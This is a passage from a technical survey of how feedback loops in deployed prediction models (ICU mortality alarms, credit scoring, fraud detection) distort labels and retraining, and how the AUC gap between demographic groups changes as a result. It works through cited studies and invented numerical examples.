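The false positive rate rises because the threshold depends on the changed labels. Suppose clinicians trust the model completely, and the hospital retrains it and resets the threshold using only the latest batch. The first model flags 20% of the patients who would survive, so only the other 80% are recorded as negatives. If the next model still flags everyone like those flagged before, plus 20% of the recorded negatives, its actual false positive rate is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36. The next two rounds raise it to 0.49 and then 0.59. If the hospital measured the rate among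 recorded negatives who had not been flagged before, it would see 20% each time. Keeping the original training data slows the increase because its labels remain correct.

The AUC stays flat because the false labels go to patients who already had high scores. A new weighted sum fitted to those labels has nearly the same relative weights as the old one, so it ranks patients in nearly the same order. The threshold for flagging does move, and the model flags healthier patients than before. A feedback loop can therefore do great harm through false alarms while barely changing the AUC gap.

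The results were different for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers trained a new model each year on all earlier data and tested the models on the stays in chronological order. When clinicians did not influence the labels, the updated models had a much higher AUC than a model trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated. With the feedback loop, they had a lower AUC than the old model.

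The damage is sometimes temporary. On artificial data drawn from a simple normal distribution, the loop lowered the AUC at first, but the AUC recovered as correctly labelled cases accumulated alongside the mislabelled ones.

The study does not report AUC by demographic group, so it cannot show whether the loop widened the gap. Its closest evidence compares patient mix with the overall AUC of the random forest that was never updated. That AUC tended to be lower in years with more women relative to men (rank correlation −0.61) and in years with a larger share of patients in their forties (−0.65). A lower AUC within those groups could explain these correlations, but so could anything else that changed between the years.

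### Update methods, trust and suspect records

The researchers also compared ways of updating a logistic regression. The false positive rate rose fastest when they adjusted the weights by one small step using only the latest batch. Refitting the model on only the past year's data was also among the worst methods. The rate rose least when they kept the original training data, whether they took one small step or refitted the model completely. Earlier research on the same hospital had recommended refitting on the past year's data because such a model adapts quickly when record-keeping changes. Discarding old records therefore helps a model adapt to these changes, but it also removes the labels that the model could not have influenced.

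The rise was much slower when clinicians trusted the model only some of the time. The researchers tried constant trust levels between 0.5 and 0.9, using random forests and XGBoost, another method based on decision trees. The clinicians' own false positive rate mattered much less, with similar results at 0.01 and 0.2.

In a more realistic test, simulated clinicians' trust in the model fell as its false positive rate rose. This helped with XGBoost but not with random forests. The simulation measured the false positive rate on each model's original, correctly labelled training data, where the random forest's rate fell because its threshold kept rising. The clinicians therefore trusted the random forest more even as it got worse on new patients.

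Another approach is to leave suspect records out of retraining. With a death rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.2, full trust turns 18% of all patients into false deaths, and recorded deaths rise to 28%. Nearly two thirds of the recorded deaths are then false. The researchers compared three remedies with an ideal one that removed exactly the false labels:

- Dropping every patient whom the model had flagged came closest to the ideal.
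- Dropping recorded deaths at random, until their share returned to its original level, worked nearly as well.
- Dropping the flagged patients with the lowest scores worked less well than dropping at random.

Dropping flagged patients also raised the AUC when there was no feedback loop, so it may work partly for reasons unrelated to feedback. Its drawback is that if the model flags a small demographic group more often than others, the hospital loses more of that group's records, including many of its true positives.

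The researchers also proposed a test for the loop, which checks whether the model flags a larger share of the recorded positives after deployment than before. For models trained on 100 patients with an initial false positive rate of 0.05, the test detected the loop after only 40 new patients, but by then the false positive rate had reached 0.254. For models trained on 1,000 patients, detection took 440 new patients, and the rate was still only 0.051.

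### Error amplification

Two years later, the same four researchers published *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022). They defined error amplification as a model getting worse when it is updated on data that its own errors have corrupted. The definition excludes cases in which a correct alarm prevents the outcome, which they considered a different problem needing other methods. Error amplification describes a model's overall performance and does not compare demographic groups, so it is different from the amplification ratio.

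This time they used neural networks with up to four hidden layers as well as logistic regression, and added datasets on income and credit risk. In most experiments, they assumed that every false alarm became a recorded positive.

The initial threshold had a large effect on later AUC. Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. On the intensive care data, that threshold had a false positive rate of 0.19. A threshold with a rate of 0.09 gave a slightly lower F1 score at first but a higher AUC on average from 2002 onwards. The threshold affects AUC indirectly, because it determines how many labels the model corrupts, and the next model's ranking depends on those labels.

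More flexible models deteriorated faster, although the number of hidden layers made no clear difference when the initial false positive rate was 0.1. At 0.2, logistic regression lost much less AUC than the deeper networks, even though the deepest network outperformed it on clean labels once enough data had accumulated. Flexible models can fit the false labels more closely. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit this kind of overfitting, greatly reduced the deterioration.

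The pattern of the false labels also affected how much a network deteriorated. Adam and colleagues compared a network with a false positive rate of 0.2, where half of the false alarms were recorded as deaths, with a network with a rate of 0.1, where all of them were. Both corrupted about the same number of labels at the first update, but the first network deteriorated much less. Clinicians who reject false alarms at random may therefore protect a model better than a stricter threshold does.

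When the researchers kept all earlier data, updating after every 500 records led to about the same AUC as updating after every 2,500, but more frequent updates did significantly more damage when the oldest data were discarded at each update.

They had little success in finding the individual false labels. On the credit data, none of three methods did better than chance. Dropping all flagged patients again worked best on the intensive care data. A cheaper alternative, which Adam and colleagues recommend, builds the expected error into training. If a share α of true negatives becomes recorded positives, a patient with a true risk p has a recorded risk of

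α + (1 − α)p

With α = 0.2 and p = 0.10, the recorded risk is 0.28, as in the calculation above. The model learns p, while training compares this adjusted risk with the recorded labels. The formula treats all true negatives as equally likely to receive a false label, but in the loop only flagged patients can receive one.

A hospital might not notice these effects. Many hospitals first run a new model in a silent trial, but such a trial cannot reveal error amplification because staff do not see the model's predictions and so cannot act on them. After deployment, the recorded labels increasingly agree with the model, which can make it appear to improve.

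### When alarms prevent deaths

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated the opposite mechanism, in which clinicians respond to a model and save patients. They used data from 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston, and varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well their treatment worked.

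They measured specificity, the share of people without the outcome whom the model does not flag, at a threshold that flagged 90% of those with the outcome. In the first scenario, a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. In the second, the hospital introduced a model for acute kidney injury and later trained a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, although no earlier model had predicted death. In the third, the hospital used both models at once, and each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

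The second scenario shows that a model can change the labels for an outcome it was not built to predict. The University of Michigan's summary of the study, *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, gives the example of sepsis. A model that helps staff prevent sepsis also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, which changes the data for every later mortality model. A hospital that wants labels unaffected by earlier models would therefore need to know about every model that could have affected a patient, including retired ones.

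Because Vaid and colleagues fixed the share of cases caught, specificity on a given set of test labels can fall only if the order of patients changes. The rising false positive rate in *Hidden Risks* could instead come from a poorly chosen threshold, with the order unchanged. However, Vaid and colleagues' specificity measures the ranking at a single threshold, while AUC averages over all thresholds, so a model could lose 20% of its specificity at that threshold and much less of its AUC. The reported losses are also for all patients together, so they don't show the AUC gap between groups.

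Vaid and colleagues found no method of updating that maintained performance in every setting. They suggest that hospitals record when clinicians use a model, so that developers can identify the patients it affected.

### What a higher AUC after deployment means

The two lists suggest that a rising AUC can be a bad sign. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved when this happens in a simple setting. A model predicts an outcome from one feature with two values. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The researchers call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful if the new treatment policy makes outcomes worse for patients with one of the two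 values.

The paper's example is radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer. A hospital that used to treat everyone wants to spare patients the treatment if they would gain little from it, so it now treats only those with a good predicted chance of surviving six months. The model predicts survival from tumour growth, and patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

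Some invented numbers show the effect on AUC. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones, and that with treatment 60% of the first half and 40% of the second survive. If pairs of patients with the same score count as half correct, the AUC is 0.60. Without radiotherapy, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 20%. The AUC rises to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two tumour types.

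Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model in this setting is always self-fulfilling if treatment raises or leaves unchanged every patient's chance of the predicted outcome. If treatment lowers that chance for every patient, the AUC always falls. Both results hold regardless of how well the model ranked patients before deployment. In their numerical experiments, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, without unusually strong treatment effects.

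Because treatment changes for only one kind of patient, the direction of the AUC change shows whether the policy did harm:

| Treatment before deployment | Treatment after deployment | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good predicted outcome | Harmful | Beneficial |
| No one | Only patients with a good predicted outcome | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Only patients at high predicted risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
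| No one | Only patients at high predicted risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row covers the typical early warning system. If such a system introduces a useful treatment for high-risk patients, its AUC should fall. A hospital that withdrew the model because of that fall would lose a system that was helping patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in this setting is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has had no effect on outcomes, so calibration does not solve the problem. Doctors either treated patients as before or changed treatment only where it made no difference.

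The proofs cover a single deployment without retraining, and they concern the AUC for all patients together. Studying the AUC gap requires applying the result to each demographic group separately. Suppose both groups start with the survival rates in the radiotherapy example, so that the gap is zero. Losing treatment cuts survival among patients with fast-growing tumours from 40% to 20% in group A, but only from 40% to 30% in group B. The recorded AUC rises to 0.71 in group A and 0.65 in group B. An auditor would see a new gap of 0.06 and might conclude that the model was failing group B, although the policy did more harm in group A.

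Such a table can't replace measuring outcomes directly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for judging past deployments. For new models, they favour trials that randomly give some caregivers access to the predictions and compare patients' outcomes.

### When the true gap widens

So far, most of the changes in the gap have come from the labels used to test the model. The gap measured against true labels changes only if the false labels lead the next model to rank patients differently, in a way that affects one group's AUC more than the other's.

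Let r be a patient's true risk of death and γ the chance that staff act on a false alarm and so cause a death. For patients whom the model does not flag, the recorded risk is still r. For those it flags, it is

r + γ(1 − r)

Suppose the next model learns the recorded risks in each group perfectly from the new data. If γ is below 1, two flagged patients keep the right order, because the formula still gives the patient at higher risk the higher value. Two unflagged patients do too. The only possible mistake is to place a flagged patient above an unflagged patient who is really at higher risk. With true risks r₁ for the flagged patient and r₂ for the unflagged one, this happens when

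γ > (r₂ − r₁) / (1 − r₁)

For example, suppose each group contains 1,000 patients. One hundred have low blood pressure and a 50% risk of death, 100 have a high fever and a 20% risk, and the other 800 have a 5% risk. The first model wrongly ranks the patients with fever above those with low blood pressure, and the hospital flags only the patients with fever. The model's AUC is 0.73, compared with 0.76 for the correct order. Retraining on true labels would correct the mistake. With feedback, retraining corrects it only if γ is below (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.375. At higher trust, so many patients with fever die that they appear to be at greater risk than those with low blood pressure.

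The table shows how this affects the gap. In the last two rows, the first model ranks the patients in group A correctly and flags those with low blood pressure instead.

| First model's mistake | Trust in group A | Trust in group B | AUC gap before retraining | AUC gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both groups | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| In both groups | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| In both groups | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 |
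| Only in group B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Only in group B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The gap stays at zero when the model makes the same mistake in both groups and staff trust it equally in both, even if retraining fails to correct the mistake. In the third row, the gap widens because staff trust the model more in group B, so retraining corrects the ranking in group A but not in group B. For the gap to widen, the model must also be able to distinguish the groups, directly or through related features. Otherwise it would learn one order for everyone, and the gap would remain zero.

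In the last row, the AUC gap does not grow, but retraining without feedback would have closed it, so the gap is 0.03 larger than in the no-feedback baseline.

In these examples, feedback prevents improvements but never lowers a group's AUC. Complete trust, where γ is 1, can lower it. Every flagged patient then dies and has a recorded risk of 100%, so the next model can no longer rank flagged patients against each other. Suppose the next model gives the top four patients in each group's list of ten the same score and keeps the others in order. The true AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.93 in group A and from 0.81 to 0.76 in group B. The true gap grows from 0.14 to 0.17, while the gap on recorded labels fell to 0.04. Group B loses more because two of its four flagged patients are false alarms, compared with one of four in group A.

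Real models also have limited data and cannot learn the recorded risks perfectly. A flexible model may fit accidental patterns in the false labels, as the neural networks did, and this could lower AUC more for a small group than for a large one. Training a model entirely on its predecessor's predictions is a more extreme case.

Equal false positive rates can corrupt one group's labels more than another's. Suppose the rate is 0.1 in both groups and staff trust the model completely, so that every false positive is recorded as a death. If 30% of patients in one group would die anyway, 19% of that group's recorded deaths are false, compared with 66% in a group where 5% would die anyway. The next model is then trained on much less reliable positive labels for the second group.

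The simulations by Adam and colleagues applied the same trust to all patients, so they cannot show whether staff in practice trust a model more for some groups than others. The researchers suggest measuring trust by having clinicians record their opinion just before and just after seeing the prediction for a random sample of patients. A hospital could then compare, across patient groups, how often clinicians accept an alarm they initially disagreed with. About 100 such disagreements per group would usually be enough to distinguish a trust level of 0.25 from one of 0.5. The MedLog system of Noori and colleagues could supply further evidence, because it can also record the clinical actions that follow a prediction.

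## When outcomes are known only for people the model accepts

Because of selective labels, a lender discovers only some of its model's mistakes. When the model wrongly predicts that someone will repay, the lender grants the loan, sees the default and can correct the model at the next retraining. But after a wrong prediction of default, the lender refuses the loan and never finds out that the applicant would have repaid.

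Retraining tends to correct a model's overestimates of how likely applicants are to repay but leave its underestimates in place, because the lender sees repayment only from people who get loans. When a model underrates a whole demographic group, few of its members get loans, so the lender collects little evidence of the mistake. Courts have the same problem with bail, because they can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. Police forces have it too, because they find crime mainly where they patrol.

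### AUC among accepted applicants

Suppose the two lists of ten now rank loan applicants by predicted chance of repayment, with + marking those who would repay, and the lender accepts the top five in each group. In group A, it lends to three people who repay, at ranks 1, 2 and 4, and two who default. The model correctly orders five of the six pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. In group B, it lends to two people who repay, at ranks 1 and 3, and three who default. The model again orders five of the six pairs correctly.

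Among accepted applicants, both groups have an AUC of 5/6, or 0.83, so the true gap of 0.14 does not appear in the data. The model misorders four pairs across all ten applicants in group B, and three of those pairs include the applicant at rank 6, whom the lender refused.

The result depends heavily on how many people the lender accepts:

| Accepted in each group | AUC, group A | AUC, group B | Measured AUC gap |
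|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.75 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

A lender that cut its acceptances from six to five per group would see a large AUC gap disappear, even though the model and the applicants were the same. With larger groups the figures would fluctuate less, but they would still depend on the acceptance rate.

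Lenders rarely know how far off such figures are, because finding out would require lending to people they normally refuse. The online lender Monedo did this in Spain, approving 1,967 applications at random. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used these loans to check estimates of a credit model's AUC. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had selected as usual. An AUC calculated only on selected borrowers typically differed from the AUC on the random sample by 0.123. An error that large could hide most gaps in AUC between demographic groups, or make gaps of similar size appear where none exist.

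Kozodoi and colleagues propose adding the refused applicants to the test with simulated outcomes. Their method draws each outcome at random using the default probability from an earlier model, calculates the AUC, and averages it over many draws. This cut the typical error to 0.011. They did not compare demographic groups. If an auditor did so and the earlier model had ranked one group badly, the simulated outcomes would follow that ranking, and the AUC for that group would look too high.

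### How well credit scores rank minority borrowers

Researchers can also learn about refused applicants from their other debts. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, did this for people who applied for US mortgages between 2009 and 2016. They counted applicants as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line within two years of applying. About 91% of the refused applicants had some form of credit that made it possible to measure default this way.

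The widely used credit score VantageScore 3.0 had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, a gap of 0.058. The AUC gap between the lowest-income quarter of applicants and the rest was 0.081. The substitute outcome is rough, since among applicants who got a mortgage, it identified only 35% of those who later fell behind on payments.

Blattner and Nelson then trained their own models to find the source of the racial gap. A model based on decision trees had a gap of 0.047 when trained on everyone together. Training a separate model for each group gave a gap of 0.048, and giving both groups equal weight in training gave 0.046. Separate weights for each group removed the gap completely in the earlier example with two features, but separate models made almost no difference here, which suggests that the credit records were less informative about minority applicants.

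Differences in credit records accounted for about half of the gap. Among minority applicants, 43% had thin files (few loans or a short history), compared with 30% of other applicants. Minority applicants were also more likely to have defaulted before, and the score ranked people with past defaults less accurately.

Lending decisions could create a feedback loop. Lenders approved 54.5% of non-minority applicants and 37.4% of minority applicants. People who cannot borrow cannot build a record of repayment, so their credit files stay thin and the next model has little data on them. Blattner and Nelson call this persistence "credit score hysteresis". They estimated that equally precise credit scores would raise the approval rate for minority applicants to 45.4%, but they did not track the AUC gap through successive models.

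Newer evidence suggests that better models can narrow the gap even with the existing records. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a conventional credit score with their own machine-learning model, using US credit records from 2006 to 2016. They classed borrowers as minority if most residents of their ZIP code were Black or Hispanic.

| Groups compared | AUC gap, credit score | AUC gap, machine-learning model |
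|---|---|---|
| Minority and other borrowers | 0.062 | 0.029 |
| Lowest-income fifth and the rest | 0.132 | 0.053 |
| Under 30 and older | 0.041 | 0.032 |

AUC rose in every group, and most in the groups that had started lowest. Albanesi and Vamossy attribute this to better predictions for people with thin files or past defaults. To check, they calculated how AUC for minority borrowers would change if those borrowers had the same mix of thin and thick files as everyone else. It would rise by 0.019 for the credit score but by only 0.004 for Albanesi and Vamossy's model.

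They present this as contradicting Blattner and Nelson, whose tree-based models narrowed the racial gap only from 0.055 to about 0.046. However, one study looked at mortgage applicants and inferred race from names and addresses, while the other looked at everyone with a credit record and classified neighbourhoods. Neither simulated a retraining loop. The newer result does show that people with thin files can be ranked more accurately than conventional scores rank them.

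### Retraining on accepted applicants

Selective labels distort the next model as well as the measurement of the current one. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, set out a round of lending as follows:

1. The lender deploys a model.
2. Applicants respond to it, for example by changing their finances.
3. The lender sees every applicant's features and calculates a score.
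4. If the score is at or above a threshold, the lender grants the loan and learns whether the applicant repays.

If a lender sees every applicant's outcome, repeated retraining can, under some conditions, settle on a stable model, which doesn't change when it is retrained on the data that results from using it. Valdrighi and colleagues use a small example to show that retraining only on accepted applicants can end up as far from this model as possible.

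In the example, every applicant would repay. A single feature x equals −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The model's score is θx, where the lender can choose any θ from 0 to some maximum B, and the lender accepts applicants who score 0 or more. The predicted chance of repayment is σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The model has no constant term, so it cannot predict that everyone will repay.

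Training minimises a loss, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to what actually happened. With everyone's outcomes, the average loss is

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^−θ)

The slope of the loss is σ(θ) − 0.1. Because θ cannot be negative, σ(θ) is at least 0.5, so the loss always rises with θ and is lowest at θ = 0. Everyone then gets a predicted chance of 50%, and the lender accepts them all.

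Suppose the lender starts with any θ above 0. It accepts only the 10% with x = 1, all of whom repay. The average loss on these applicants is log(1 + e^−θ), which falls as θ rises, so retraining raises θ to B. If B is 5, the model predicts a 0.7% chance of repayment for each of the other 90%, although they would all repay. Further retraining changes nothing, because the lender keeps refusing the same people.

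The applicants in this example never react to the model, so the missing labels cause the whole failure. However, AUC is undefined because there are no negatives. The result concerns the distance between two values of θ and does not show that selective labels widen the AUC gap.

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a less extreme loop, in which a lender retrained its model over 500 rounds on everyone it had accepted so far. When tested on accepted applicants, the model appeared to let through only 1.4% bad loans, but the figure was 21% on a representative sample of new applicants. Across 100 runs, the share of bad loans averaged 6 percentage points higher than with a model trained on everyone's outcomes. This difference was greatest when the lender accepted few people.

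### Groups that the model never accepts

In the most extreme case, a lender never accepts anyone from a group, however often it retrains its model. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, call this censoring, which they define as a system never observing any outcome for people with certain features. Censoring may do no harm if these people would default, but the lender cannot check whether they would.

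They describe four ways in which censoring can begin:

- The first training data may leave out people in the group who repaid.
- The group's labels may contain more errors than other people's.
- A lender may raise its threshold, perhaps during a recession, and collect no data on the group from then on.
- The group's features may change, for example because its members stop reporting that they own a home.

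In their main simulation, 15% of applicants belonged to the affected group. The researchers removed from the initial data everyone in the group who had repaid, so that the first model learned to expect defaults from the group. They then ran 12 rounds, each with 100 new applicants plus people reapplying after a refusal. The lender never accepted anyone from the group. With complete initial data, it would have accepted 59% of the group's applications.

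The lender's own data did not show this. The AUC on the outcomes it observed was slightly higher with censoring (0.795) than without (0.779), but the true AUC was much lower with censoring (0.671) than without (0.777).

These AUCs are for all applicants together, and the AUC gap may have changed far less. The model was a logistic regression with weights for group membership and two features that everyone had. The missing data mainly distorted the membership weight, which shifts all the group's scores equally. Most of the fall in AUC therefore probably came from misranking between groups, which the xAUC measures but the AUC gap does not.

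### Recourse and random acceptance

Chien and colleagues tested two ways to end censoring. One is random exploration, in which the lender accepts a small share of the people it would otherwise refuse. The other is recourse, telling refused applicants what they could change to get accepted, such as paying off part of a debt. In the simulation, everyone who received this advice followed it before applying again.

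The table gives results for a setting where the recommended changes actually improved people's chances of repaying. Weighted exploration favours the people with the lowest predicted chance of repayment.

| Method | Observed AUC | True AUC | Applications accepted from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.795 | 0.671 | 0% |
| Random exploration (1% of refusals) | 0.783 | 0.738 | 15% |
| Weighted exploration (1% of refusals) | 0.790 | 0.744 | 21% |
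| Recourse | 0.767 | 0.727 | 42% |
| Recourse and random exploration | 0.767 | 0.738 | 53% |
| No censoring | 0.779 | 0.777 | 59% |

Recourse got many more people in the group accepted, while exploration improved the ranking slightly more. Both methods raised the true AUC but lowered the observed AUC, so a lender that judged them by its own data would conclude that they had made the model worse.

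Recourse works less well when people can change their features without changing their chance of repaying. In one simulation of this, the true AUC was 0.697 with no safeguard, 0.707 with recourse and 0.763 with random exploration. Recourse can also be impossible to follow. When Chien and colleagues limited how far applicants could improve a single feature in one test, the group could not reach the threshold and stayed censored.

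Exploration can be slow to produce data on a small group. If the group makes up 1% of refused applicants and the lender randomly accepts 1% of all refused applicants, Chien and colleagues calculate that observing one member will take 100 rounds on average. That figure fits a lender that refuses about 100 people per round, but a lender that refuses 10,000 would observe about one member per round. Either lender would need to observe many more than one member before the model changed.

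Random acceptance can also harm the people the lender accepts. Many will default, which damages their credit records and makes later loans harder to get. Weighted exploration makes this more likely because it favors applicants with the worst predictions. Random acceptance also treats people with identical features differently. Chien and colleagues note that this could violate the right to equal treatment if a US court did it when predicting reoffending.

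### Filling in the missing outcomes

A lender that wants to avoid these costs can try to make up for the missing outcomes during training. The simplest method is to record every refused applicant as a default. On the Monedo data, Kozodoi and colleagues found that this lowered the AUC from 0.798 to 0.668, the worst result of the ten methods they compared.

Fraud detection systems commonly do something similar. When a bank blocks an application to open an account, it never learns whether the applicant was a fraudster, but it often records the case as fraud and trains the next model on it. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) simulated this practice in four monthly rounds, using over 500,000 applications to a large bank. In each round they set the threshold so that the false positive rate appeared to be 5%.

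The actual false positive rate was higher than the apparent rate and kept rising. For older applicants it went from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last, and the difference between age groups also widened. The researchers then gave each age group its own threshold to make the two groups' rates equal, but the thresholds relied on the same faulty labels, and the difference still tended to grow. Discarding old data seemed to bring the apparent and actual rates closer together but increase the difference between age groups. The study did not report AUC, and as in the intensive care simulations, false positive rates can rise a long way without any change in how the model ranks people.

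Kozodoi and colleagues had more success by labelling only some of the refused applicants. Their method first sets aside those least like the accepted applicants, because any guess about them would be unreliable, and those most like them, because they add little information. A simple model then labels the remaining applicants for whom it makes the most extreme predictions, adding more defaults than repayments. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data, and the process repeats until the estimated performance stops improving. This raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817. The researchers still call the potential of such methods modest, and in their simulations this one helped only when the lender accepted fewer than about 20% of applicants.

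Setting aside the most unusual applicants might also disadvantage a small demographic group. If most of its members are unlike the people the lender has accepted before, the method will leave many of them out, and the next model will learn no more about them than the last one did.

Valdrighi and colleagues avoid guessing individual outcomes. They assume only that each refused applicant's chance of repaying lies somewhere between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Let ℓ₀ be the model's loss if the applicant defaults and ℓ₁ its loss if the applicant repays. If the true chance of repaying is p, the expected loss is

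ℓ₀ + p(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

This is a straight line in p, so its highest value is always at l or u. Training on that highest value would protect the lender against the worst case, but the formula has a kink where the worst case switches from one limit to the other. The researchers replace it with a smooth loss that is always slightly higher:

ℓ₀ + log(e^(l(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)) + e^(u(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)))

If the two limits are equal, this is the ordinary expected loss plus log 2, a constant that doesn't affect training. Accepted applicants keep their ordinary loss, because the lender knows their outcomes.

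The limits on a refused applicant's chance of repaying come from similar applicants whom the lender accepted at some point. Suppose the chance of repaying can change by at most 0.15 for each unit of distance between two applicants' features. If accepted applicants two units away from the refused applicant repay 60% of the time, the refused applicant's chance must lie between 30% and 90%. The limits can only tighten as the lender accepts a wider range of people.

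Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining once with this loss produces a model within a bounded distance of the one that full data would produce. For logistic regression, the bound is proportional to the average width of the limits, where accepted applicants have a width of zero. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the lender refuses many people and has never accepted anyone like them.

They tested the method on 100,000 simulated applicants over 400 rounds. The applicants were 12% Black and 88% white, and their credit scores and repayment rates followed US data. After each round, credit scores rose for people likely to repay and fell for people likely to default, by an amount that depended on the model's prediction. Training penalised differences between the two groups' average scores.

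For refused applicants, the average width of the limits soon fell from 1 to about 0.1, and eventually to 0.08. The final model had a loss of 0.336, close to that of a model trained on everyone's outcomes, and its parameters were a distance of 0.212 from those of the stable model. Retraining on accepted applicants alone did worse on both measures. Adding accepted applicants from the previous few rounds barely helped, because those rounds had left out mostly the same people.

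The method requires an estimate of how quickly the chance of repaying can change between similar applicants, and a lender cannot get this from only the applicants its model accepts. When Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants, they got 0.287 instead of the correct 0.15. The loss rose by only 0.001, but the distance from the stable model grew to 0.363. So even this method may require lending to some applicants at random.

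The experiment measured loss, distance between parameters and differences in acceptance between the two groups. It was unlikely to show retraining changing the AUC gap, because the model used only credit score and race, and so ranked people within each race by credit score alone. Retraining would not change that order unless the weight on credit score became negative. Any change in the gap would have had to come from the simulated changes in people's credit scores.

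### When the gap grows and when it closes

None of these studies tracked the AUC gap between demographic groups through repeated retraining, but an invented example shows how selective labels could widen it. Suppose two groups of 1,000 loan applicants each include 400 homeowners (90% would repay), 300 tenants with steady jobs (70%) and 300 tenants with new jobs (50%). In both groups, the first model correctly ranks homeowners highest but wrongly ranks tenants with new jobs above those with steady jobs. Its AUC is 0.63 in each group, whereas the correct order would give 0.72.

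The model also gives everyone in group B a lower score than similar people in group A. As a result, the lender accepts everyone in group A but only the homeowners in group B. The next round of training data shows which tenants in group A repay more often, so the retrained model corrects their ranking. The data has no new outcomes for tenants in group B, so the model keeps their old ranking if it can treat the groups separately.

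| Model | AUC, group A | AUC, group B | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Retrained on accepted applicants | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Retrained after lending to enough refused applicants at random | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |

The gap grows because most of group B scores below the threshold, and it stays at 0.09 as long as the lender keeps refusing the same people. Lowering every score in a group doesn't change the AUC gap at first, but here it determines who gets a loan, and the lender can discover the model's errors only for those people.

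If the model had to use one order for both groups, what the lender learned from group A would also correct the ranking in group B, but only if the same order were right for both. Suppose instead that in group B, tenants with new jobs repay 70% of the time and those with steady jobs 50%. The first model then ranks group B correctly, with an AUC of 0.72. Retraining on accepted applicants applies group A's order to everyone, which raises group A's AUC to 0.72 and lowers group B's to 0.63. Across both groups, each kind of tenant repays 60% of the time on average, so a model trained on everyone's outcomes would score them equally and have an AUC of 0.68 in both groups.

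The gap closes once the lender has outcomes from across the range of scores in both groups. Lowering the threshold slightly would not be enough if the misranked people were far below it. Accepting a few people at random would not help either if the sample was too small to show a difference.

In the first version of the example, the lender would need outcomes for about 90 tenants of each kind in group B to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between repayment rates of 70% and 50%. If it accepted a random 1% of the group's 600 refused applicants each round, it would get about three of each kind per round and need 30 rounds. If it accepted 10%, it would need three rounds. Either way, it would make about 180 extra loans, and about 72 of the borrowers would default.

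## When a group's share of the training data changes

When someone stops using a product, or a police force stops patrolling a street, the next training set loses the whole record, whereas a lender that refuses an applicant still has the application. This loss can start a feedback loop. If a model serves one group badly, its members leave or the model's users give them less attention. The next training set then contains fewer of them, so the next model fits them less well and drives more of them away.

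Research on this loop has mostly tracked loss, accuracy or group shares rather than AUC, but the earlier two-feature example shows how the AUC gap could change with a group's share of the training data.

### How the AUC gap depends on a group's share

In that example, the best scoring directions for the two groups are 60 degrees apart, and a model with one set of weights has to use a direction in between. As a simplification, suppose this shared direction is the average of the two best directions, each taken as a unit vector and weighted by its group's share of the training data. In real training, the direction would also depend on how many positives each group has and how the groups' features differ.

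| Group B's share | Degrees from A's best direction | Degrees from B's best direction | AUC, group A | AUC, group B | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0 |
| 25% | 14 | 46 | 0.848 | 0.769 | 0.079 |
| 10% | 5 | 55 | 0.855 | 0.730 | 0.125 |
| 5% | 3 | 57 | 0.855 | 0.716 | 0.139 |

When group B's share falls from 25% to 10%, the AUC gap rises from about 0.08 to about 0.13, an amplification ratio of about 1.6. Group B's AUC falls by 0.04, while group A's rises by less than 0.01. A further drop in group B's share, to 5%, adds only about 0.014 to the gap. The gap cannot exceed 0.154 in this example.

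The average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by group size, rises from 0.829 to 0.842 as the share falls from 25% to 10%, mainly because fewer of the remaining users belong to the group with the lower AUC.

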